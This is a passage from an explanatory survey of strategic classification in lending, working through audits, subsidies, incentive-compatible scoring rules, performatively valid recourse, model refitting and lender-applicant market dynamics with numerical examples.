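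However the labels are read, almost everyone improves and almost nobody misreports as improvement becomes free. The labels matter more for whether the lender gives advice. According to Chen, the lender prefers to advise nobody at values of 0.6 or more, whereas at 0.4 or less its profit peaks when it advises between 10% and 25% of rejected applicants. If these values are the share of the cost still to pay, the lender starts to give advice only once the subsidy reaches somewhere between 40% and 60%. Weak subsidies also mostly help people whose recourse costs are already low, and can widen gaps between groups.

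### Honest applicants who fail an audit

Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies to audits partly because a mistaken audit can impose a large fine on someone who told the truth. Estornell and colleagues rule this out by assuming that audits are reliable. In practice, an auditor might check an honest report against a credit file that contains someone else's debt.

Suppose an audit wrongly fails an honest report with probability e and misses a lie with probability m. Improvers now risk a penalty too, so the limit on the recourse cost falls from a(v + C) to

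a(1 − m − e)(v + C).

With 20 audits per 100 approved reports and a fine of 1, mistakes at rates of e = 5% and m = 10% lower the limit from 0.4 to 0.34, so people improve by up to 6.8 points instead of 8. Mistakes also harm honest applicants. If all 100 reports were honest, the lender would wrongly punish one person on average.

Successful deterrence makes the remaining penalties less fair. Stopping all misreporting in this example would take about 56 audits per 100 approved reports. Everyone who failed an audit would then be innocent, nearly three people for every 100 approved. The lender could deter misreporting equally well with 10 audits per 100 and a fine of about 10, which would wrongly punish one in 200 approved applicants. An honest applicant's expected loss would be the same, but each person wrongly punished would lose about 11 times the value of acceptance.

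Auditing rarely and fining harshly is cheaper for the lender, but the lender doesn't bear the harm this does to honest people. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem, so the best audit policy may differ when audits can fail.

Lenders can reduce these mistakes without giving up audits. Suppose the lender repeats every failed audit and punishes only people who fail twice. If errors in the two audits are independent, the chance of wrongly punishing an audited honest applicant falls from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of catching an audited liar falls from 90% to 81%, and people still improve up to about 6.5 points. The second audit would need a different source of information, because an auditor who used the same faulty credit file would repeat the mistake.

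Subsidies avoid wrongful fines, but somebody has to pay for them. The lender has a reason to contribute because it benefits when applicants improve. Chen and colleagues leave open how to balance the expense against the lender's profit. They also write that subsidies require no power to verify what applicants say. This is true of a free class on managing money, but a funder that paid part of people's debts would have to check that the debts existed and that the money went toward them. Otherwise, applicants could misreport to get the subsidy as well as the loan.

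A subsidy also works only if lying has some downside. A lender that spent its whole budget on subsidies would carry out no audits. If lying had no other downside, even a person who paid only 5% of the recourse cost would do better by misreporting.

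## Acceptance rules that make improvement pay

Audits and subsidies cost money, whereas the lender has to choose an acceptance rule anyway. The lender decides which features to use, how to weight them and where to set the threshold. Using only features that nobody can change would prevent gaming, but it would also give applicants no reason to improve. A better rule would make real improvement the easiest way to pass.

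### Dividing effort between honest and dishonest activities

Kleinberg and Raghavan model a person who has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features at a known rate, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the features and announces a rule for combining them into a score. The evaluator can choose any *monotone* rule, meaning one in which better features never lower the score. The person then divides their effort to get the highest score they can.

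In their classroom example, the teacher marks a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework. If the test counts for a share w of the final grade and returns don't diminish, an hour adds:

- 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 points to the grade when the student studies;
- 3w points when the student cheats on the test;
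- 3(1 − w) points when the student looks up homework answers.

If the test counts for 80% of the grade, cheating adds 2.4 points an hour and is the best choice. With equal weights, each dishonest activity adds only 1.5 points an hour, so the student studies. Studying is a slower way to raise either mark alone, but it raises both at once, so it is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

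If the dishonest activities add 5 points an hour instead of 3, the student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of looking up answers. Both marks stay the same, and the student has 12 minutes left to raise them further. This works whatever weights the teacher chooses, so no grading scheme can get the student to study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. For any activity, let κ be the least total effort, spent on any mix of activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of that activity would. Since an activity can always replace itself, κ is never above 1. They prove that:

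- if κ is below 1, no monotone rule will get the person to put any effort into the activity;
- if κ equals 1, some rule makes it optimal to put all of their effort into it.

For studying, κ is 1 when the dishonest activities add 3 points an hour, and 0.8 when they add 5. In the second case, the teacher could still get students to study by marking a third piece of work, such as a presentation. If studying also adds 2 points an hour to that mark and a dishonest shortcut adds 5, replacing an hour of studying would take 72 minutes of dishonest effort. With equal weights, studying adds 2 points an hour to the grade and each dishonest activity adds about 1.7.

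A lender can apply the same idea by basing its decision on several records that a real change would affect together. A real raise shows up in declared income, bank deposits and tax records, but an invented one changes only declared income unless the applicant falsifies the other records too. This makes lying harder, but it doesn't help if one easy lie can change every record the lender uses.

### Why a weighted sum is enough

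Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever some monotone rule can encourage a particular division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. Here is the argument for a single activity, such as studying, without diminishing returns.

1. Find the cheapest replacement for one hour of studying. Its cost is κ.
2. Give each feature a price per point, so that no activity earns more than 1 an hour. Among all such prices, pick those at which studying earns the most.
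3. A standard theorem of linear programming, called duality, guarantees that these highest earnings equal κ.
4. If κ is 1, there are therefore prices at which studying earns 1 and nothing else earns more. Using them as the weights makes studying a best response.

When the dishonest activities add 3 points an hour, a weight of 0.25 on each mark works, because an hour of studying earns 1 and an hour of cheating earns 0.75. When the dishonest activities add 5 points an hour, no weight can exceed 0.2 without letting one of them earn more than 1, so studying earns at most 0.8. With diminishing returns, the right weights may be different, but whether they exist still depends only on κ.

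Some honest activities can each be encouraged alone but not together. Suppose an hour on an essay adds 3 points to the essay mark, an hour on a lab report adds 3 points to the lab mark, and an hour of copying adds 2 points to both. The teacher can get honest work on either one by counting only its mark. But splitting an hour of honest work equally between the two adds 1.5 points to each mark, and copying adds the same in 45 minutes, so no grading scheme will get the student to work honestly on both. Finding the largest set of activities that a rule can encourage together is NP-hard.

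These results assume that everyone being evaluated has the same options and that the score itself is the reward. But a lender makes yes-or-no decisions about people who start from different positions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave both complications open.

### One rule for applicants with different features

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies yes-or-no decisions about such mixed groups. In its linear model, an applicant is qualified if a weighted sum of features reaches a true standard, which the lender knows. Raising some of these features makes the applicant more qualified. The others are informative at their original values, but raising them is only gaming. Each point added to a feature lowers the applicant's utility by an amount that depends only on the feature, and acceptance raises it by 1.

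As in Shrivastava and colleagues' model, applicants who respond therefore raise only the feature that increases their score most for the effort it takes. If, under the true standard, that feature is improvable, the lender should use the true standard as its rule. Everyone who can make the effort needed to become qualified then does so, and Ahmadi and colleagues prove that no other rule does better.

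The problem is harder when gaming earns more points than improvement for the same cost. Suppose a lender awards points for savings and for credit accounts, and applicants are truly qualified if the two add up to 60. Saving costs 0.05 a point, so an applicant can gain up to 20 points by saving. Opening unused accounts costs 0.04 a point, so an applicant can gain up to 25.

Under the true standard, everyone who responds opens accounts. The lender could raise the threshold by 25, to 85. This accepts exactly the people who were qualified at the start, but nobody improves. Alternatively, it could cut the weight on accounts to 0.8, so that both routes add the same amount to the score for their cost. (Ahmadi and colleagues assume that applicants then choose to improve. A slightly lower weight would give them a reason to.) With a threshold of 56, this rule makes the right decision about all four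 of these applicants:

| Savings and account points | Savings + accounts ≥ 60 | Savings + accounts ≥ 85 | Savings + 0.8 × accounts ≥ 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 30 (qualified) | passes unchanged | opens accounts and passes | passes unchanged |
| 30 and 20 (10 short) | opens accounts and passes unqualified | fails | saves 10 points more and passes qualified |
| 20 and 30 (10 short) | opens accounts and passes unqualified | fails | saves 12 points more and passes qualified |
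| 18 and 20 (22 short) | opens accounts and passes unqualified | fails | fails |

The last applicant can't afford to become qualified, so failing them is correct. Ahmadi and colleagues give a fast method that either finds a linear rule of this kind or proves that none exists. It takes each improvable feature in turn and looks for weights and a threshold that meet four conditions:

- the chosen feature adds the most to the score for its cost;
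- everyone who is already qualified can pass;
- nobody who can't afford to become qualified can pass;
- everyone who can afford it passes, and only by becoming truly qualified.

Such a rule qualifies as many people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified, but it doesn't always exist. For example, one applicant might have 50 points for savings and none for accounts, and another 12 and 30. Both could save enough to become qualified. With a weight of 1 on savings, the threshold must be at least 60 to make the first applicant save enough. The weight on accounts can't exceed 0.8, or people would open accounts instead of saving. The second applicant can therefore reach only 12 + 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 56, so no linear rule qualifies both.

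### Accepting any of several profiles

The lender could instead publish a list of target profiles and accept anyone who reaches one of them. If the targets are (60, 0) and (30, 30), the first of these applicants saves 10 points more, the second saves 18 more, and both become qualified. So weighted sums are not enough once applicants differ. Ahmadi and colleagues note that Alon and others had already found nonlinear rules more powerful when people differ in how their effort affects their features.

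A target that helps one applicant may be easy for another to game. Suppose the lender also lists the target 40 and 20, and the applicant has 30 and 20. Saving 10 points more would make that person qualified at a cost of 0.5, but opening accounts to reach 30 and 30 costs only 0.4. Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm would handle this as follows.

1. Start with every target on the list.
2. If anyone's cheapest target is one they would reach without becoming qualified, delete that target.
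3. Repeat until nobody games.

The algorithm deletes the target of 30 and 30 from the list. The applicant with 30 and 20 now saves up to 40 and 20, and the one with 50 and 0 still saves up to 60 and 0. The applicant with 12 and 30 can't reach either target and gives up. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the algorithm qualifies as many people as the original list of targets allows without accepting anyone unqualified.

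This guarantee can prevent a lot of improvement, because the lender must delete a target if a single person games it, even if it would have led a hundred others to improve. A lender willing to make a few bad loans could keep such a target. However, finding the best list for a given number of bad loans is NP-hard, and so is finding the best targets when the lender has no list to start from.

The lender doesn't have to know applicants' costs. It can publish a list of targets, see which ones people choose and delete any that someone reaches without becoming qualified. About 1,060 applicants are enough for a list of ten targets, by Ahmadi and colleagues' formula. The lender can then be 95% sure that it will wrongly accept at most 5% of applicants, and that the share it correctly accepts is within 5 percentage points of the best possible. But it has to find out whether each person became qualified,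 and in lending this may mean making the loan and waiting to see whether it is repaid.

Keziah Naggita, one of the four researchers, restates these results and adds an empirical study in a 2026 thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*. The linear model treats every increase in an improvable feature as real, so a lender using it would still need to check that applicants' savings exist.

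### Training a rule on past data

A lender rarely knows the true standard and has to estimate its rule from past applicants. In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, Chen and colleagues build the incentive to improve into this estimation. Their method chooses the rule h that minimizes

R_M(h) + λR_I(h).

R_M is the share of people the rule misclassifies if they respond by changing only manipulable features. R_I is the share it rejects even after they make the best change they can to improvable features alone. With λ near zero, the method only guards against manipulation. A higher λ puts more weight on giving people an honest way to pass, and an extremely high λ makes the rule accept everyone.

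Chen and colleagues prove that if a rule puts any weight on a manipulable feature, almost everyone who responds will change that feature at least a little. This is because their cost function works like straight-line distance, so changing one feature by 3 and another by 4 has a total cost of 5, not 7. Applicants therefore lower their total cost by spreading their changes across features, whereas applicants in Ahmadi and colleagues' model change only one.

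Dropping every manipulable feature would prevent manipulation, but it can throw away useful information. Doing so barely changed the error rate in data on credit card defaults but raised it from 23.1% to 33.6% in the adult income data.

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of training a rule. Each cell below shows the error rate if everyone manipulates, followed by the share of unqualified people who could pass by changing only improvable features.

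| Rule | Credit card defaults | Adult incomes | German loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 34.7%, 43.7% | 49.2%, 26.0% | 39.3%, 31.7% |
| Drops manipulable features | 29.7%, 40.8% | 33.6%, 61.7% | 36.1%, 34.0% |
| Treats every change as fake | 36.9%, 34.6% | 28.6%, 31.9% | 37.1%, 29.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 29.4%, 55.5% | 29.0%, 52.1% | 34.2%, 53.0% |

The new method combines a low error rate with a high chance of passing honestly on all three datasets. When nobody changes anything, it is somewhat less accurate than the rule that ignores responses. Its error rate is 27.2% versus 23.1% on the income data and 34.7% versus 30.9% on the German loans, though the two rules are almost equal on the credit card data. Raising λ from 0.01 to 10 generally increased both the share who could pass honestly and the error rate under manipulation.

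The second figure in each cell is a weaker measure of improvement than it seems. It counts people who could pass by changing only improvable features, but applicants free to choose would also change the manipulable ones, which the experiments make easier to change. Those who pass may still be unqualified, so a more lenient rule can look better on this measure without making anyone more likely to repay.

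The method also depends on correctly sorting features into improvable and manipulable ones. In a test on artificial data, Chen and colleagues deliberately labelled one manipulable feature as improvable. Their rule then had an error rate of 25.3% under manipulation and gave 23.0% of unqualified people an honest way to pass. A rule that simply dropped the features still labelled manipulable did better, with an error rate of 10.5% and an honest way to pass for 39.7% of unqualified people.

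In an earlier version of the work, *Strategic Recourse in Linear Classification*, Chen, Wang and Liu show another way such a rule can go wrong. A rule they trained on credit card data would have led one applicant to lower their level of education to win approval. They added a penalty for encouraging changes in a forbidden direction, and with a strong penalty the rule led the same applicant to reduce the number of months overdue instead. Moving from a moderate penalty to the strong one raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.1% but reduced the share of unqualified people with an honest way to pass from 55.6% to 39.9%.

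### Where to set the threshold

If applicants have only a single score, the lender has no weights to adjust and can only move the threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* compares two lenders that maximize their own returns, one that ignores applicants' responses and one that anticipates them. Under the paper's assumptions, the one that anticipates them sets a higher threshold, and fewer unqualified people are accepted by manipulating. If improving is easy enough, more people are also accepted by improving.

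The earlier example with uncertain success shows how this can happen. In that example, applicants within 6 points of the threshold misreport, and those between 6 and 12 points short improve. Suppose the unqualified applicants all score between 50 and 54. With a threshold of 56, they are 2 to 6 points short and misreport. With a threshold of 62, they are 8 to 12 points short and improve. A threshold of 70 would be too high, because they would all give up. Raising the threshold also burdens qualified people who score below the new level.

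A higher threshold encourages improvement only if applicants further from it prefer improving to misreporting. In Ahmadi and colleagues' linear model, raising the threshold under the true standard never encourages improvement, because gaming costs less at every distance. In the running example with a threshold of 60, the nearest applicants improve and the rest misreport. If the threshold rose to 70, the applicant with a score of 58 would be 12 points short instead of 2 and would switch from improving to misreporting.

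The paper's proof needs several assumptions beyond those behind its three response patterns:

- People with higher scores are more likely to be qualified.

- The scores of qualified and unqualified people each follow a symmetric distribution with limits at both ends. The average unqualified person scores below every qualified person, and the average qualified person scores above every unqualified one.
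- Manipulating costs the same and adds as much for qualified people as for unqualified ones, while improving adds at least as much for qualified people.
- Everyone follows the same response pattern, with improvement either cheap or too expensive for anyone to choose. The proof leaves out the pattern with moderate costs.

Other assumptions concern how far each action can move a score. For example, when improving is easy, the range of scores at which people choose to improve must be wider than the range of unqualified people's scores. Together, these assumptions describe a lender whose score already separates good borrowers from bad ones fairly well.

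The paper relaxes some of them in simulations based on real FICO score distributions for two groups of borrowers, varying the share of qualified applicants from 10% to 90%. When few applicants were qualified, the lender that anticipated applicants' responses set a lower threshold than the one that ignored them. This is probably because a lender who expects no one to improve demands a very high score from such a risky group, while a lender who expects applicants to improve does better with a threshold they can reach.

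More unqualified people improved under the lender that anticipated applicants' responses, and the difference was largest when few applicants were initially qualified. Manipulation by unqualified people mostly fell, although it rose slightly when fewer than about 25% of applicants were qualified. Anticipating responses can therefore encourage improvement even when it doesn't raise the threshold.

The simulations probably exaggerate how much improvement a threshold can produce. They assume that improving adds 0.45 to 0.85 to an unqualified person's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a cost only one and a half times that of manipulating. The paper bases these gains on reports that real improvements add 45 to 85 points to a credit score. But FICO scores run from 300 to 850, so these gains are only about 8% to 15% of the range. With gains that small, far fewer unqualified applicants would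 be close enough to the threshold for improving to be worthwhile.

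## What happens when many applicants respond and the model is refitted

Lenders periodically refit their models on recent borrowers, some of whom changed their applications in response to the last model. Suppose 100 applicants report low debts and 80% of them would repay, while another 100 report high debts and 40% would repay. The lender accepts any group in which at least 70% would repay. If everyone with high debts reports low ones, the lender accepts all 200 applicants and 120 repay. Only 60% of those who report low debts now repay, so the refitted model rejects everyone who reports them, including people whose debts were low all along.

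If the second group really pays off its debts, and this raises its repayment rate to 80%, low debt predicts repayment as well as it did before. Even an increase to 60% would keep the average at 70%, which is just enough. Manipulation makes a feature less informative because it adds unqualified people to the group that has the feature, but improvement need not make it less informative, since it also changes the people who join. *Causal Strategic Classification* similarly separates shifts in the data due to strategic behavior from those due to the behavior's causal effects.

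### A higher cutoff under the same model

Jabbari pointed out that advice can fail even if the lender never refits its model, because a fixed number of loans can push up the cutoff. If 100 people apply for 40 loans, at most 40 of the 60 rejected applicants can get a loan later, and reaching 40 would require displacing everyone the lender first accepted.

In Jabbari's simulations, when everyone who could reach the old cutoff was advised to do so, they put in effort but their acceptance rate barely rose. Higher targets worked better but required more effort. On Californian income data with personalized targets, raising the maximum effort per applicant from 0.25 to 1.5 increased acceptance among initially rejected applicants from 9.6% to 51.4%, while average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the 1.5 limit, a single target for everyone achieved about the same acceptance rate with an average effort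 of 0.61.

Some of this effort is wasted because applicants compete with each other. In one simulated population, advising every eligible person instead of a selected group raised the average effort by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised acceptance only from 13.9% to 14.4%. On German credit data, acceptance was 31.2% when everyone followed the advice and 20.9%, about two thirds as high, when half did. These rates don't count the people who lost their places to applicants who succeeded by following the advice.

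### When advice survives refitting

A recommendation has *performative validity* if it still wins acceptance after the lender refits the model to the people who followed it. König and colleagues define this by comparing two models, each as accurate as its data allow. The lender fits the original model, L̂, before anyone acts. It fits the second, L̂ᵐ, to a mixture of those records and records of rejected applicants who have followed the advice. The advice is performatively valid for a set of profiles if

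L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x)

for every profile x in the set and every possible mixture. Since 1 means acceptance and 0 rejection, the refitted model must accept every profile in the set that the original accepted.

König and colleagues prove that this holds if

A ⊥ Lᵖ | Xᵖ,

where A is the action, Xᵖ is the applicant's features afterwards and Lᵖ is whether they are then qualified. In words, once the lender knows someone's final features, knowing how they got there doesn't help predict whether they are qualified. The refitted estimate for a profile averages the people who always had it and those who moved to it, so if both groups are equally likely to be qualified, the estimate stays the same. Misreported debts break this condition, because people with low debts repay 80% of the time and people who only claim to have them 40%.

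If there are no hidden common causes, the condition can fail in only two ways. Either the advice changes an effect of qualification, such as GitHub activity in the hiring example, or the lender uses such an effect to decide whom to advise or what to recommend.

König and colleagues give an example of advice that changes an effect. A psychiatric hospital decides whether a patient may spend the day outside by adding a general score to the score from a quick mood test. Higher is better on both, and the hospital agrees if the total is at least zero. A patient with −1 on the general score and +1 on the test has a 50% chance of being safe that day, which is just enough. But patients with the same general score who reach +1 only by learning to give better answers have a 16% chance. If they make up half of the patients with these scores, refitting the model lowers the estimate for the whole group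 to 33%, and the hospital refuses them all.

More surprisingly, advice to change a cause can also fail. In another example, half of all job applicants have a degree. Everyone also has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the company can't see. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The company requires at least a 50% chance of being qualified:

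| Profile | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 55% | accept |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 100% | accept |
| No degree, inactive | 0% | reject |

Suppose the company advises the rejected applicants to get a degree. The degree qualifies only those with autonomy above 0.45. Their autonomy is at most 0.55, so only 18% of them would qualify. If one in five degree holders followed this advice, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 47.6%. (The paper gives 48.4%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The refitted model therefore rejects everyone with a degree. The degree is as useful as before, but the company can no longer use GitHub inactivity to identify people with low autonomy once they have degrees.

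Improvement-focused recourse aims to make the applicant qualified. If it could estimate each person's own chances, it would not recommend the degree here, because 18% is far below any sensible target. A simpler version that assumes only the causal graph is known would use the 55% average for all degree holders and might still recommend the degree.

König and colleagues give two conditions that each guarantee that advice to change only causes is performatively valid. One is that the unseen influences change between applications, as the weather might for the hospital's patients. The other is that these influences stay the same and the features reveal as much about them after the action as before. This is true, for example, in linear models where the unseen influences are added on.

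### Three kinds of advice after a refit

König and colleagues tested this in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data, where the model predicted first-year grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the outcome, and was set up so that the effect was easier to change. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, which aim only at acceptance, therefore recommended changing the effect, while improvement-focused recourse recommended changing the cause.

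A third of the records used to refit the models came from people who had followed the advice. The table shows the change in advice-followers' acceptance rate, in percentage points. "Noise" refers to the unseen influences, and ranges cover two versions of causal recourse.

| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 to −90 | 0 |
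| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 to −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College admissions | −81 | −81 to −79 | 0 |

In the nonlinear setting with multiplied noise, people who changed the effect were also 12 to 16 points less likely, on average, to be qualified than expected from their features, but this rarely changed the decision. Improvement-focused recourse kept its acceptance rate even in settings where the theory doesn't guarantee it. In the cubic setting, people who followed one version of this recourse were more likely to be qualified than others with the same features, so refitting didn't harm them.

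As in the 2022 simulations, these results depend on the chosen costs, and the students' responses were simulated too.

### Why honest recourse can increase errors

A lender may make more mistakes after giving advice even if everyone follows it honestly. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's error rate with and without recourse in two extreme cases. In the "compliant" case, people who change their features become as likely to be qualified as those who already had the new features. In the "defiant" case, they are only as likely to be qualified as they were before the change.

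Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying. Rejecting them all is a mistake in 10 cases. Standard recourse takes them only to the approval threshold, where the chance of repaying is 50%. If their chances really rise to 50% and they get loans, 50 default, so mistakes rise from 10 to 50. If they get loans but their chances stay at 10%, 90 default, so mistakes rise to 90.

More generally, if q is an applicant's chance of repaying before the change and q′ is their chance afterwards, rejecting them was wrong with probability q and accepting them is wrong with probability 1 − q′. The chance of an error falls only if q′ is greater than 1 − q. Someone who starts at 10% must get above 90%, and someone who starts at 40% must get above 60%. An accurate classifier rejects only people who are below 50%, so advice that raises them just to 50% can't reduce errors.

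Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse to the threshold increases the error rate of the most accurate possible classifier in both the compliant and defiant cases, as long as some rejected people act on it. In an example with two groups whose bell-shaped distributions overlap, the error rate rises from just over 10% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case. The result extends to less accurate classifiers if clearly more than half of the rejected people who act were initially unqualified.

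Fokkema and colleagues assumed the compliant case in their experiments. On census data, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30% under one common recourse method, and the error rates of five neural networks rose from 16% to between 27% and 38%. But errors fell from 15% to 5% for a model built from many decision trees. Errors also fell in an artificial dataset where a straight-line boundary fitted the data so poorly that more than half of its original decisions were wrong. Nobody observed the real outcomes of people who changed their features, so the experiments used a separate model to estimate them.

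They call recourse harmful when it increases errors, but this seems too strong. In the example with 100 applicants, 40 more people become able to repay. If the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, its total profit on the new loans is zero, the same as when it rejected everyone. The error rate rises because rejecting someone who would repay counts the same as lending to someone who defaults. But the 50 people who default may well be worse off, and that is a better reason to aim for more than the threshold.

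A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also make its rule stricter. Fokkema and colleagues show that, for suitable families of rules, the lender can then accept the same people as before, but some have to change their features first. In the defiant case, accuracy stays the same and applicants make the changes for nothing. In the compliant case, accuracy generally improves because some accepted applicants have become more likely to repay.

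### Fitting the rule and the advice together

A new rule leads to new advice, which changes the data again. Avasarala and colleagues include this whole loop in one model. The lender predicts an applicant's outcome as a weighted sum of features, w·x, and recommends the action a that maximizes the new prediction minus the cost:

w·(x + Gₓᵀa) − (1/κ)aᵀCa.

C holds the costs of changing the features, and a higher κ makes changes cheaper. The matrix Gₓ adds up knock-on effects, such as the extra savings that come from a higher income. Setting the derivative to zero gives

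a* = (κ/2)C⁻¹Gₓw.

The recommended change to a feature is therefore larger if the feature has more weight, costs less to change or raises other features that add to the prediction. Suppose income and savings each have a weight of 1, and each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings. A unit of income then adds 1.5 to the prediction and a unit of savings adds 1. If κ is 2 and the costs are 3 for income and 1 for savings, the applicant adds 0.5 to income and 1 to savings. The extra income raises savings by another 0.25, so savings rise by 1.25 in total.

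A separate set of effects determines how the true outcome changes, and these effects are zero for features that are only proxies. A rule is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data it produces gives the same rule.

A simple case shows how repeated refitting can reach a stable rule or miss it. Suppose the only feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and equals the true outcome until people respond. All changes to it are proxy gaming, and a weight of w leads everyone to raise it by kw. Fitting the weight by least squares then gives

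new w = 1/(1 + k²w²).

If k = 1, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at about 0.68. If k = 3, it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, everyone inflates the feature, so the lender cuts the weight. Applicants then have little reason to inflate the feature, so it becomes reliable again and the lender restores most of the weight.

This happens only because the model, like the one in the paper, has no constant term. The formula for a* doesn't include the applicant's own features, so everyone makes the same change. A constant term would let the lender subtract that change and keep its original weight. This wouldn't work for a lender that advises only rejected applicants, because only they would change their features.

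Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges if κ is small enough, but in their experiments the guarantee covers only values up to about 10⁻⁸. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, refitting converged within a few rounds at every value they tried. On simulated loan data, it failed to converge when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On both datasets, the stable rule predicted outcomes better than one that ignored people's responses, and its advantage grew with κ. It was also close to the best rule that a long search found.

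The Taiwanese clients' responses were simulated too. Avasarala and colleagues replaced each client's default record with a probability from a logistic regression and estimated the strength of each causal link by regression. The results are therefore evidence that the method works when the lender's causal model is correct, but they don't test whether that model is correct.

### Lenders and applicants who keep adapting

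Applicants may respond imperfectly, and lenders may compete. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026) model a market in which lenders tend to copy more successful lenders and applicants tend to copy more successful applicants. Lenders choose a moderate or a strict threshold. Qualified applicants can leave their features alone or pay to raise them further, and unqualified applicants can fake their features or improve them.

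The lender gains 15 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. Acceptance adds 50 to an applicant's payoff, a real change subtracts 5 and faking subtracts 1. Each cell gives the lender's payoff, then the applicant's.

| | Qualified, no change | Qualified, raises features | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | 15, 50 | 15, 45 | −50, 49 | 15, 45 |
| Strict lender | 0, 0 | 15, 45 | 0, −1 | 0, −5 |

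In this version, moderate lenders can't detect faking. If half of the applicants are qualified, the market develops as follows.

1. Faking pays unqualified applicants 4 more than improving with either kind of lender, so faking spreads.
2. A moderate lender then loses 17.5 per applicant on average when qualified applicants change nothing, while a strict one breaks even. Lenders become strict.
3. Strict lenders reject qualified applicants who change nothing, so these applicants pay 5 to raise their features.
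4. Strict lenders now earn 7.5 per applicant, and a moderate one would still lose 17.5, so no lender relaxes its threshold. Unqualified applicants have no reason to improve, because strict lenders would still reject them.

Lenders in this market accept all the qualified applicants and reject all the fakers, so their decisions are perfectly accurate. That accuracy doesn't show that qualified people are overspending and nobody is improving. If more than 50/(50 + 15), or about 77%, of applicants are qualified, lenders can also stay moderate and tolerate the faking, because the good loans cover the losses.

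Now suppose moderate lenders can detect faking, so that a faker who applies to one gets −1 and the lender gets 0. Applicants do better by improving than by faking once more than 8% of lenders are moderate. Moderate lenders do at least as well as strict ones with every type of applicant, so they spread. When more than 90% of lenders are moderate, qualified applicants do best by leaving their features alone. The market ends up with moderate lenders, no overspending and honest improvement. In Couto and colleagues' 2025 version, which assumes unlimited numbers of lenders and applicants, 96% of starting points led to this outcome.

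With only 10 lenders and 290 applicants, half of them qualified, the market still has strict lenders, overspending and faking about 14% of the time. In a small group, a bad strategy can take over by chance. If one lender is strict and the other nine are moderate, the paper's formula gives roughly a 2% chance that all nine eventually copy the strict one. With 100 lenders, the chance is practically zero. Once all lenders are strict, applicants adapt to them, and moderate lenders then earn no more than strict ones, so the market can take a long time to recover.

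The 14% figure depends on how reliably lenders copy more profitable rivals. In these simulations, a lender that compares itself with a rival earning 15 more per applicant switches to the rival's strategy only 57% of the time. Real banks would probably notice such a difference more reliably, which would make the bad outcome rarer. Having fewer lenders isn't always worse, since overspending is most common with about 30 lenders when faking goes undetected and 80% of applicants are qualified.

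A moderate lender can't realistically detect every fake. The 2025 paper finds that recourse can lead all unqualified applicants to improve. This requires only strict lenders to detect fakes and offer recourse, while moderate lenders remain easy to fool. When lenders start evenly split between strict and moderate, about 65% end up strict, and qualified applicants still overspend.

If the market starts with a larger share of moderate lenders and improvers, it can cycle. Faking spreads when most lenders are moderate, so lenders become stricter and applicants start improving again. Lenders then loosen their thresholds because strict ones turn away qualified applicants who have changed nothing. When a good loan is worth 10 instead of 15, the cycles center on a market where 92% of lenders are moderate and 20% of unqualified applicants fake. Couto and colleagues also find that lenders who retrain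 faster can end up in a market where faking by unqualified applicants prevails.

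## Unequal costs and the burden on qualified applicants

A lender that raises its threshold to keep out misreporters also rejects some people who would have repaid, unless they put in money or effort to reach it. This happens even when changing or misreporting features is equally hard for every applicant. But the difficulty also differs between groups. For example, paying off a debt is harder on a low wage, and the effort and risk of misreporting vary too. A stricter threshold can make these differences matter more.

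### What a stricter threshold costs qualified applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* defines a person's burden, b_f(x), as the lowest cost of moving from their features x to features that the rule f accepts. The *social burden* is the average of this cost over qualified people:

B₊(f) = E[b_f(x) | y = 1],

where y = 1 means that the person is qualified. The burden is zero if the rule accepts every qualified person as they are. It includes the cost of reaching the threshold even for people who would rather give up than pay it.

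Suppose that applicants who score 60 or more are qualified, that each extra point costs 0.10, and that gaining points doesn't make anyone more qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, so applicants will gain up to 10 points to be accepted. Five qualified applicants score 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78, and five unqualified ones score 46, 51, 54, 57 and 59.

| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected | Social burden |
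|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 75 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |

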